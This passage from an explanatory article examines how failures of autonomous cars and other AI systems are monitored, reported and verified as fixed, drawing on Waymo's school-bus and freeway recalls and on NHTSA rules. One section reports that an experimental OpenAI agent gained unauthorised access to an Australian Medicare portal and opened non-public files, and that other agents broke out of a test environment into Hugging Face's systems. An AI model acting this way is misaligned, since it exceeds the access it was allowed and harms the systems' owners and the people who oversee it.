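or about one in 1,000. The monitor has done something useful, because it has picked out trips that are 1,000 times more dangerous than average. But whoever responds to its alarms will usually go about two weeks between real ones and deal with around 1,000 false ones in the meantime.

The false-alarm rate matters far more here than the detection rate. Raising detection from 99% to 100% would catch one more dangerous situation about every four years. To make half the alarms real, engineers would have to cut false alarms to about one per million trips.

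Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per trip is hard to achieve. A monitor that checks the car 20 times a second makes 24,000 checks on a 20-minute trip. If the checks were independent, it could raise only one false alarm in 24 million checks to meet that target. Neighbouring checks are usually similar, so the real requirement is looser, but the monitors in the table still fall far short of it. Yang and Wang saw no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, which they calculate is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%. If each run counted as one trip, that could mean up to 18,000 false alarms a week in this fleet.

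Confirming the 99% detection rate on the road would also take more than 11 years. By the rule of three, the system would have to detect about 300 dangerous situations in a row, and one occurs every two weeks.

Designers therefore suppress alarms, which they can do by raising the threshold, waiting for the alarm to persist, or delaying the response, as Uber did with its one-second pause before emergency braking. Each method also suppresses some real alarms. On the simulated highway, Cheng and colleagues' monitor flagged 21 of the 25 crashes and 30 of the 50 safe runs at the stricter of the two thresholds they tried. When they required three consecutive frames of warning, it flagged only 19 safe runs but missed five more crashes.

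Leaving false alarms in place can also cause harm. Yang and Wang give the example of a car braking suddenly on a clear highway, where the stop could cause the kind of crash the monitor was supposed to prevent. Suppose cars in the example fleet brake hard after every alarm, and each real alarm prevents one serious crash. The monitor would do more harm than good if more than about one in 1,000 false stops caused an equally serious rear-end crash. False alarms also "train operators to disregard alerts", so people may ignore a real one.

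### What should happen after an alarm?

A company can tolerate more false alarms when the system's response to them is less disruptive, and slowing down is the least disruptive response. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) describes a US National Academies report which recommends that an uncertain car slow down and take more pictures. A car that slows from 40 to 30 mph needs 44% less distance to stop, and its sensors have more time to resolve the uncertainty. Passengers would hardly notice 500 such slowdowns across 500,000 trips.

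If the doubt remains, the car may have to stop. Engineers call a safe stopped state a *minimal risk condition*. The right place to stop depends on the hazard. Staying put would have been best for the Cruise car in San Francisco, but a car stopped in a freeway lane is a hazard. A car may therefore need a backup that can keep driving for a while. Yang and Wang suggest a second AI model of a different design or, preferably, a simpler, non-AI controller with only basic functions. To work when the main system fails, the backup can't depend on the same faulty component.

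Handing control to a person is the weakest response when the danger is seconds away. In the simulated junction crashes, the collision monitor gave a median warning of 2.8 seconds before impact. The Tempe operator had needed three seconds to respond to an earlier alert, and at 45 mph a car travels almost 200 feet in that time. Besides taking the wheel, the person must look up, find the hazard, decide what to do and do it, and the car then needs more time to respond.

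Better monitoring may not make these handovers easier, because a driver who rarely has to help gets less practice and is more prone to automation complacency. Handover works better when the software can predict well in advance that it will need help, for example when the car is nearing the edge of its operating domain. It can also work once the car has stopped somewhere safe and a remote worker has time to look at the scene.

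### Is a separate, simpler checker better?

Engineers can add a separate *guard* that checks a complex system and can override it, instead of relying on the system to judge itself. Bloomfield and Rushby favour this approach because a guard can be much simpler than the system it checks. If the guard uses conventional software, engineers can examine its whole design. For example, an AI system may fly a drone freely within a permitted area while a conventional navigation system monitors the drone's position and turns it back at the boundary.

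A self-driving car is harder to guard because the guard needs data on what is on the road. If that data comes from the main system, the guard will miss whatever that system misses. For example, if the perception software fails to detect a pedestrian, the guard will approve a path that hits her, even if it correctly checks the path against every pedestrian the software did detect.

Engineers can give the guard its own sensors and simpler perception. It doesn't need to distinguish bicycles from pedestrians, and can treat everything as an obstacle with a safety margin around it. The Volvo emergency braking that Uber switched off was roughly this kind of guard. But simple guards tend to respond crudely. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, the main system correctly recognises a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, while the guard detects only an obstacle and brakes hard. Simple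 guards also cover only some dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions.

The main system and the guard will fail together more often if the same scenes tend to defeat both. If each fails in one dangerous situation in 10,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail in only one in 100 million. But if 1% of the main system's failures happen in scenes that also defeat the guard, such as a person lying in an unusual position in the dark, both will fail in about one situation in a million, which is 100 times as often. Bloomfield and Rushby say it isn't feasible to prove independence at the level required, because that would take as much testing as proving the safety of the whole system. They also see no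 strong reason to assume independence, since some scenes are hard to interpret.

The proposed compromise is to use several layers of protection, as nuclear power plants do. In a car, a safety system with its own AI perception would step in early and gently, for instance by changing lanes to avoid the box. A conventional emergency brake would remain as the last resort and would be needed less often. Engineers could also provide different backups for different conditions, such as radar-triggered braking in slow traffic and cameras that look further ahead on highways. This design seems sensible, but it is more complicated, and the layers could give conflicting commands.

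The objection about shared blind spots is strongest when perception fails, as it did in Tempe, and weaker when the car perceives the scene correctly but takes the wrong action. Waymo's cars had working sensors when they passed stopped school buses, and even a guard that shared their perception might have prevented this. Its designers would have needed to include a rule against passing a school bus with flashing red lights and ensure that no other feature could override it.

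## Who finds the failures that the system misses?

When a car makes a confident error that its monitors also miss, somebody has to find it by searching the company's records or by seeing the car do something wrong. In the school-bus case, journalists, Waymo's engineers and school districts each found part of the evidence. The table is a rough guide to the main channels:

| Channel | What it can catch | Speed | What it leaves out |
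|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own logs | Almost anything the cars record, including near misses | Seconds to months | Events nobody thinks to search for |
| Remote staff | Cars that ask for help or register an impact | Seconds | Cars that drive on confidently |
| Mandatory crash reports | Crashes the company knows about | Five days to about six weeks after it learns of them | Near misses, blocked roads, mileage |
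| Police and other public bodies | Traffic offences and obstruction | Minutes to months | Whatever their staff don't see or have no time to write down |
| Bystanders' videos | Striking behaviour in public places | Hours to weeks | Empty roads, and the reason for the behaviour |
| Lawsuits | Internal documents and data about one event | Years | Harmless events, and cases settled privately |
| Public incident databases | Published events from many companies | Days to years | Whatever nobody publishes |

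A company's logs cover far more than any other source, but outsiders usually can't search them, and the company may not want to know what they contain. Bystanders can film a car without the company's permission, but a video of a strange manoeuvre rarely shows whether the fault is in one car or the whole fleet. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over its records, but the process is slow. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash in April 2019 that involved its Autopilot driver assistance. The plaintiffs' evidence included data their own expert had recovered from the car.

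### What companies must report in the United States

The main US crash-reporting rule began as NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021). The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies to the companies NHTSA names in it, including vehicle manufacturers, suppliers of driving software and equipment, and fleet operators. They must report a crash on a public road if the automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A company must therefore still report such a crash if its software handed control to the driver a second before impact.

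| Most serious result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag deploys, or a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle has to be towed away | Within 5 days | No report |
| Other damage, probably above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
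| Damage of $1,000 or less | By the 15th of the next month, but only if the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | No report |

Companies originally had to report serious crashes within one day and send an update on the tenth day, according to Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS* (2021). *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) describes a 2023 amendment that added a five-day deadline for less serious crashes. The 2025 amendment gave companies five days to report any serious crash. It also introduced the $1,000 threshold and stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes in which towing was the only serious result. NHTSA said it aimed to reduce the burden on companies while keeping the safety benefits.

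The longer deadline probably matters less than the loss of some reports, since NHTSA can take weeks to open an inquiry, as it did in the school-bus case. If another driver lightly bumps a driverless car from behind, the company no longer has to report it. One such bump means little, but a car that often brakes for no reason would be hit this way many times, so the reporting threshold may hide an early sign of a fault.

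The deadline runs from the day the company has *notice* of the crash. NHTSA defines notice broadly to include media reports, customer complaints and lawsuits, even if the company hasn't verified them. A company can't wait to finish investigating before it reports a crash, but it has nothing to report if it never hears of one. Manufacturers of Level 2 cars are more likely to miss a crash, because they have sold the cars and depend on the data the cars send back or on what customers tell them, whereas the operator of a driverless fleet can inspect every car at the end of the day.

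The order also relies on companies to report truthfully, but Cruise left the dragging out of two written reports to NHTSA. Companies can face civil penalties for late, incomplete or false reports of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA publishes most of what it receives, but companies can ask it to withhold the software version, whether the car was within its operating domain, and parts of the written account of the crash. Outsiders need these details to judge whether two crashes had the same cause.

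The 2025 version still seems to be in force. It runs for three years from April 2025, and NHTSA's driverless-car measures of 30 July 2026 did not change crash reporting, judging by the summaries in Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) and Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). A month earlier, the agency had withdrawn its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary programme on the safety and transparency of automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has since asked Congress for mandatory safety management systems and national data-sharing, so companies may eventually have to share more.

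### Why raw crash counts mislead

The order does not require companies to report their mileage, so the crash reports alone can't show which company's cars crash more often. Suppose one company's cars crash 100 times in 50 million miles and another's crash 20 times in two million miles. The first company has five times as many crashes, but its cars crash twice per million miles, compared with ten times for the second.

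Even when crash counts are adjusted for mileage, a company that is better at noticing crashes can look more dangerous. If two fleets both crash five times per million miles, but one company detects every crash and the other detects only 60%, the second will appear 40% safer. The roads also matter, as does the severity of the crashes, which is why IIHS left minor ones out of its comparison.

Crash counts are even less reliable for comparing Level 2 systems with driverless cars, because manufacturers of Level 2 systems don't have to report minor crashes. Some companies also put their systems in the wrong category under earlier versions of the order, and NHTSA has been working with them to correct the data. The data also contain duplicates that have to be removed before counting crashes, because companies file updated reports and two companies may report the same crash.

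The reports are more useful for finding crashes that resemble each other. NHTSA gives this as one of the order's purposes in a filing reproduced by omb.report, a website that collects US government paperwork. It says the data may show common patterns or systematic problems with particular vehicles. For instance, Avride's series of similar crashes was a good reason to investigate its small fleet, even without the exact mileage.

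### Near misses and the example of aviation

NHTSA's order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. This includes crashes between other road users if the automated car contributed to them, for example by forcing another driver to swerve. But the order does not require companies to report incidents without an impact, such as the Atlanta school-bus event and the blocked ambulance in San Francisco.

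On 8 July 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless cars that it had found "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers. According to Mondaq, the agency had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA can investigate such events when it hears of them, but it will learn of only a few from crash reports, because they can happen without a crash.

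Reporting near misses is useful because they are usually more common than harm. Suppose a fault makes a car behave dangerously, and one in 100 such events ends in a crash. If companies report only crashes, the regulator will on average hear of the fault at the hundredth event. If they also report a tenth of the near misses, it will hear at about the ninth.

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

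The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976, partly in response. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report anything they consider unsafe, including their own mistakes. The reports go to the space agency NASA, which can't punish the people who send them. NASA's analysts may call the person for details, then remove anything that could identify them, warn the aviation authorities of urgent hazards and add the report to a public database. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the person sent NASA a report within ten days, but accidents and crimes don't qualify.

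This system can't show how often near misses happen, because reporting is voluntary and people have different reasons to report. It also depends on someone noticing the danger, which is a problem for driverless cars because there is no driver to report a near miss. Remote workers, test operators and engineers could file reports, but they would need protection from their employers as well as from the regulator.

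The sensors on self-driving cars already record most near misses. Companies could define events that software can count, such as passing a school bus with its stop arm out or entering water that might be too deep, and share the totals and some recordings. Airlines already search flight-recorder data for unstable landings in a similar way. The events would need to be defined carefully, because reporting every hard stop would send the regulator too many examples of good driving, but a list limited to known dangers would miss new ones.

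There are also faults that produce no near misses, such as the Cruise car's wrong response after a collision.

A near-miss reporting system would also have to protect companies. A company that reports 1,000 near misses may look worse than a rival that reports ten, although it may just have searched harder. If regulators or journalists rank companies by these totals, companies will have a reason to search less.

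### What public incident databases add

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a news article or other public account of harm or near harm that appears to involve an AI system. Editors check whether the event fits the database's definition of an incident, then either attach the account to an existing incident or create a new entry. One incident can have dozens of reports, so counting reports would measure publicity more than harm.

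The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies mostly on software that collects news articles from around the world, picks out those that seem to describe an AI incident or hazard, groups articles about the same event, and classifies each event by features such as type of harm and industry. The software covers far more news than a small group of editors could read, but it may misclassify an article or count one event twice. The monitor also usually cannot independently establish what caused an event.

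Both databases depend heavily on the press, which can bias them enormously. Suppose there are ten fatal crashes and 10,000 wrongful refusals of benefits in a year. If journalists cover 90% of the crashes but only one in 10,000 refusals, a database will contain nine crashes and one refusal. Its totals may also rise because reporters have become more interested in AI, even if the systems haven't become more dangerous.

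People are therefore unlikely to first discover a failure through these databases. The databases are more useful for checking whether a similar failure has happened elsewhere. A city about to buy software that flags benefit fraud could look up earlier cases and ask its supplier how the product avoids the same mistakes.

### The Medicare portal breach

A case from outside driving shows how long a failure can last when none of these channels catches it. In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental *agent*, an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks using software tools. The agent was for internal use only and lacked some of the safeguards on OpenAI's public products. OpenAI had asked it to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia.

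The agent was supposed to use published statistics but had trouble finding them. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, then gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. There it opened non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records.

The dates are unusually precise because the Australian government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct the timeline. The access took place early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

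| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access to the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
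| About 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The government's announcement makes the news | 97 |

OpenAI discovered the Medicare incident through a review of its earlier training and testing, not through an alarm. It began the review after other OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was looking for similar behaviour and found the Medicare incident among billions of runs. The evidence had been in the company's records for almost two months, but apparently nobody had looked for it until a more conspicuous failure gave them a reason to.

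By early October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data with its AI models, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

Services Australia did not detect the breach on its own. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that it "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government would investigate why its systems had missed it (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). To Services Australia, an AI agent looking for statistics on a statistics website may not have stood out much.

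The detection lag was at most 54 days for OpenAI, which could stop its agent. For Services Australia, which could repair the portal, the lag was 84 days if measured to OpenAI's email, or 88 if measured to the agency's own confirmation. OpenAI sent the email 29 days after it recorded the incident. During that time, someone else could have used a weakness that OpenAI knew about and the agency did not.

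OpenAI attributed this delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That aim was reasonable, but the first notice was still inaccurate. The email said there was no evidence the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys, but the company's later public statement, quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI had also sent the email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours. Kwon told the hearing that the company had learned to inform people sooner, even with partial information.

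OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The company says that its current monitoring would have detected the activity and called staff to review it urgently. This may well be true, but it is easy to design an alarm for a known incident. Tests by outsiders, using incidents that OpenAI's engineers had not seen, would be more convincing. The company has also cut off live internet access in these research environments and gives models stored copies of web pages instead, which should prevent this type of breach even if the monitoring misses it.

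### What a legal deadline can change

Australian law did not clearly require OpenAI to report the breach. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that notification was at their discretion, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

The European Union has chosen fixed deadlines. Under Article 73 of its AI Act, the provider of a *high-risk* AI system must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or probably did, and no later than:

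| Type of incident | Days after the provider becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 |
| Death | 10 |
| Any other serious incident | 15 |

The provider can send an incomplete report first and add details later, which avoids the choice OpenAI thought it faced between speed and accuracy.

This duty will have little effect for some time. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, including credit scoring and decisions on public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The Act largely leaves cars to separate vehicle-approval rules, and its list of high-risk uses omits automated trading. Makers of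 the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay".

Article 73 would not have applied to an experimental model in Australia, but under its 15-day deadline, counted from 12 August, OpenAI's report would have been due on 27 August, two weeks before its email. Under NHTSA's five-day deadline, it would have been due on 17 August. Neither rule would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach. When a deadline starts only once a company is aware of a failure, the company can even benefit from not looking, unless the law also requires it to monitor its systems.

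In November 2026, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review of the breach and announced plans for a new AI regulator, with legislation to follow in 2027. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the recommendations include considering a requirement to report AI misbehaviour within a fixed time and exploring protections for people and companies that report incidents, near misses and weaknesses. The law firm notes that the announcement did not mention limits on how authorities may use incident reports. Without such limits, companies' lawyers will have good reason to keep reports as short as the law allows.

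## How can anyone tell that a fix has worked?

After a company fixes a rare failure, a few weeks without a recurrence are weak evidence that the fix worked, because the failure probably wouldn't have recurred in that time anyway. In 2025 and 2026, Waymo fixed two faults, one in how its cars behaved around stopped school buses and the other in how they behaved around freeway construction. Similar incidents happened after both fixes.

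### School buses

Austin's school district, Austin ISD, has cameras on all 519 of its buses to catch drivers who pass them illegally. Its bus drivers never reported a Waymo car. The district's police found the violations only when the Atlanta incident prompted them to review the footage, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. They counted 19 violations from the first day of school, 19 August 2025, to 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

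Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November with a letter headed *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). They wrote that five violations had happened since Waymo's assurance, including one while a student was still in the road. They demanded that Waymo stop operating while children travel to and from school, about eight hours a day, but Waymo refused.

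Those five violations are weak evidence that the repair failed. Waymo began installing the update on 5 November and finished on 17 November, so some or all of the cars may still have been running the old software. But Waymo had clearly reassured the district too early.

By 1 December the district had counted a 20th violation, according to The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers*. The old software can't have caused this one. On 5 December Waymo announced a recall but said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It filed the recall on 10 December.

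Early that month, the district had also lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different makers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. The district's transport director said that "another two or three violations" followed, according to Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026). On 19 December, a Waymo car drove through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus (Education Week, 2026). The count reached 24 by mid-January, including the case in which a remote worker wrongly told a car that there was no bus with active signals. The NTSB later began looking into another pass that happened on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026).

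On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query* (RQ26006), an inquiry into whether the remedy in an earlier recall was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. It also reports six violations recorded by Atlanta's public schools. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026".

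A recall query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) explains, but the query itself is not a finding that the fix failed. The NTSB's separate investigation of the school-bus incidents was also still open.

The repair may have done some good even though NHTSA found that most of the incidents came after it, because the period after the fix was much longer. Suppose there were ten incidents in the 13 school weeks before the fix was complete, and 20 in the roughly 36 school weeks afterwards. Two-thirds of the incidents would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by more than a quarter. Still, if the repair had removed the problem, there would have been hardly any incidents after it.

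The majority can't come from Austin's list alone, since 19 of its first 24 violations happened before the fix was complete. NHTSA probably has other incidents from Waymo's own records. According to Bot Mutiny, the agency's public summary treats the total as confidential, so outsiders can't work out how the rate changed.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began carrying the public on freeways in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. The table gives the main events of 2026, up to the repair and after it:

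| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix |
| From 20 April | Waymo reviews these events and restricts freeway driving until it has improved how its cars learn of closures and respond to them |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
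| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 copies of the system |
| 16 June | Waymo begins to install the new software |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway operations |
| 29 July | Freeway rides for the public return, starting in Phoenix |
| 5 November | Three cars enter an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, California |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police vehicles that are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco |
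| 11 November | California's DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways |

The dates up to June come from Waymo's recall filing. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports the return to public service, and Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) gives the dates of the November incidents.

The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Its ban covers driverless testing as well as commercial service, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that a DMV spokesman pointed out that similar incidents in May had led to restrictions and corrective actions before the November incidents occurred. Waymo said that the recent encounters on US 101 involved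 no injuries or collisions. It also suspended commercial freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority.

Five Waymo cars made the same mistake on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 5 November, as one would expect from a common-cause failure. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). They were isolated in that they happened on only a few days.

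### Why a patch can fail

Engineers may repair a real fault that caused only some of the failures. Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA covers only cars that yielded to a school bus and then moved off, and it links 12 citations to that fault. Even if all 12 came from Austin, seven of the district's 19 violations probably had another cause. Austin's transport director said that some cars had not stopped at all, which doesn't fit the recall's description. In the January incident, the car drove on because the remote worker gave it a wrong answer, which a change to the software's priorities would not correct.

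Engineers may also define the problem too narrowly. In April, Waymo's cars ignored signs on ramps leading to planned construction zones, and Waymo improved how its cars dealt with freeway closures. A month later, cars drove between cones from an open lane into a closed one. The June recall covered construction zones more generally, but on 6 November the problem was a moving line of police vehicles. All these could be treated as one wider problem, such as places where workers or police have temporarily changed the usual rules of the road. The DMV seems to take this wider view, as it wants evidence that Waymo's cars can deal with construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). The interim remedy for flooded roads had a similar weakness, because it kept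 cars away only from places where Waymo expected flooding.

But a wider category is harder to repair and test. Engineers can teach software to recognise a row of cones from examples, but it's much less clear what would count as enough examples of "temporary rules". Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, made a related point when he said an automated car often "can't understand context" (quoted in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways*, 2026).

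A third danger is that the patch creates a new conflict between goals. The school-bus fault began this way, when an update changed the effect of an older feature. The June freeway remedy also changes the car's priorities. Waymo says the new software ranks construction zones higher relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one.

That should help, but a new ranking can cause new mistakes. If the software mistakes a few stray cones for a construction zone, a car may slow down sharply in fast traffic. If a crash blocks the open lane, the safest way past may be through the cones. And a car that now stays put for a school bus may block an ambulance behind it. These cases are hypothetical, but they show why engineers must also check situations that the old software handled well.

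Engineers usually begin by replaying the recorded failures in simulation with the new software. Passing this test is necessary but proves little by itself, because the engineers designed the patch with those failures in mind. A better test uses recorded incidents that the engineers didn't see until they had finished the patch. If the software handles the known incidents but fails on the others, the patch is probably too narrow.

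Waymo reported "successful validation" of its school-bus patch but did not describe the method. The parking-lot test in December used real buses from several makers, which is useful for checking whether the software recognises them, but a parking lot is a poor substitute for a busy street. According to the NTSB, three other vehicles passed the bus in the January incident after the Waymo car had stopped, and a fourth passed before the remote worker answered. The investigators have not said whether the passing vehicles influenced the worker or the software.

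### How many clean miles does a repair need?

Suppose a failure happened once per million miles before a repair. By the 3/N rule, about three million miles without a recurrence would show with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen, though not by how much. To show that the failure is now at least ten times rarer, the fleet would need about 30 million such miles.

If the failure recurs during the test, the fleet needs more miles to support the same claim:

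| Recurrences during the test | Miles needed to show any improvement | Miles needed to show a tenfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 30 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 47 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 63 million |
| 3 | 7.8 million | 78 million |

A company should choose the length of the test in advance. If it keeps driving until the results look good, its chance of approving a useless fix rises above 5%.

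Even a good repair can fail these tests. One that makes the failure ten times rarer has a 74% chance of going three million miles without a recurrence, but only a 5% chance of going 30 million, because about three recurrences would be expected over that distance. A repair must make the failure a hundred times rarer to have a 74% chance of passing the longer test. One that only halves the rate will still pass the shorter test 22% of the time, so three million miles without a recurrence doesn't mean the problem is gone.

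A fleet that drives two million miles a week could finish the shorter test in 11 days and the longer one in 15 weeks. For a failure that happened once in ten million miles before the fix, the shorter test would take 15 weeks and the longer one almost three years. By then the company would probably have updated the software many times.

These figures also depend on knowing the old failure rate, but engineers have often seen the failure only once. Suppose it happened once in a million miles, and the fleet then drove three million clean miles after the repair. If the repair had done nothing, the failure would have been equally likely to fall anywhere in those four million miles, so there was a 25% chance that it would fall in the first million. That chance is far too high to show that the repair worked. The fleet would need 19 million clean miles after the repair to bring it down to 5%.

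Proving that a repair has failed can be much easier than proving that it has worked. If a company claims to have eliminated a fault, a single recurrence from the same cause refutes the claim. NHTSA therefore has to establish in its query what caused the later school-bus incidents. If they had other causes, the November patch may have worked as Waymo designed it to, even though the cars still passed stopped school buses.

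### When exposure changes

A mile driven after a repair is useful evidence that the repair worked only if the fault could have shown up during that mile. If a fleet drives two million miles a week through a nine-week summer holiday, it adds 18 million miles to its record but meets almost no school buses. If all those miles were counted as evidence, almost any patch for a school-bus fault would seem to have worked.

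Austin's figures show how much this matters. Before the fix, the district recorded about 1.5 violations a week. It recorded five more between 17 November and mid-January, a little over eight weeks. At the old rate, one would expect about 12 in that time, and there would be only a 2% chance of five or fewer, so the fix seems to have helped. But the period included Thanksgiving and Christmas. If the schools were closed for three of those weeks, the expected number falls to about eight, and the chance of five or fewer rises to 20%. The improvement could then easily be luck. (This rough calculation treats the old rate as exact and the violations as independent.)

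Waymo's later record is stronger evidence. On 9 November, Waymo reported that it had received no citations since March. Excluding an 11-week summer break, there were about 21 weeks of school between the beginning of April and that date. With no violations in 21 weeks, the 3/N rule puts the upper limit at about one every seven weeks, roughly a tenth of the old rate. If Waymo's claim is accurate and its cars still meet as many school buses in Austin, they have probably become much better at stopping for them. This doesn't show that the previous November's patch worked, because violations continued for months after it and later changes may explain the improvement.

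Citations are also an imperfect measure. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, a camera has to record a car passing the bus, then staff at BusPatrol, the district's contractor, filter the video, and the district's police decide whether to issue a citation. A district without cameras might issue no citations even if cars often passed its buses illegally. Citations would also fall if Waymo sent fewer cars past Austin's schools, even if the software hadn't improved.

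Counting wrongful passes per encounter with a stopped school bus would be better. Suppose the old software wrongly passed one bus in 500. Engineers would need about 1,500 encounters in a row without a wrongful pass to show any improvement, and 15,000 to show a tenfold one. If the fleet met 300 stopped buses a week during term, the first would take five weeks of term and the second 50. School holidays would delay the result without distorting it. Waymo seems to have such data, because its engineers first found the fault by analysing how often its cars passed stopped buses.

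A gradual release can also help. If half the cars in a city get the patch and the rest keep the old software for a few weeks, the two groups can be compared under the same holidays, weather and construction. Waymo installed its school-bus patch in stages over 12 days, but at Austin's rate of 1.5 violations a week, there would have been only two or three to compare. A longer comparison would have meant knowingly leaving the fault in half the cars. When a fault endangers children, it seems better to repair every car at once and accept weaker evidence.

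The freeway record has similar problems. Waymo's public freeway rides had been running for about five months before the first incursion in its recall filing. After the rides returned, 14 weeks passed before the incident near Burlingame. The fault had taken longer than that to become apparent the first time, so those 14 weeks were little evidence that the repair had worked. Waymo also brought the rides back gradually, through a list of interested passengers, and later added Austin. Without the number of freeway miles and construction zones in each period, nobody outside the company can tell how much the incident rate changed.

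The number of incursions is misleading too. Waymo's filing lists 13 before the recall, but they fell on only three dates, and the three cars in November, after the repair, entered the same closure. The apparent drop from 13 events to three is therefore a drop from three dates to one, and so few dates can't show a change. Companies also tend to release a repair after a bad day, such as the one on which seven cars entered a construction zone, so the following weeks will usually look better even if the repair does nothing.

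### Acting before anyone is hurt

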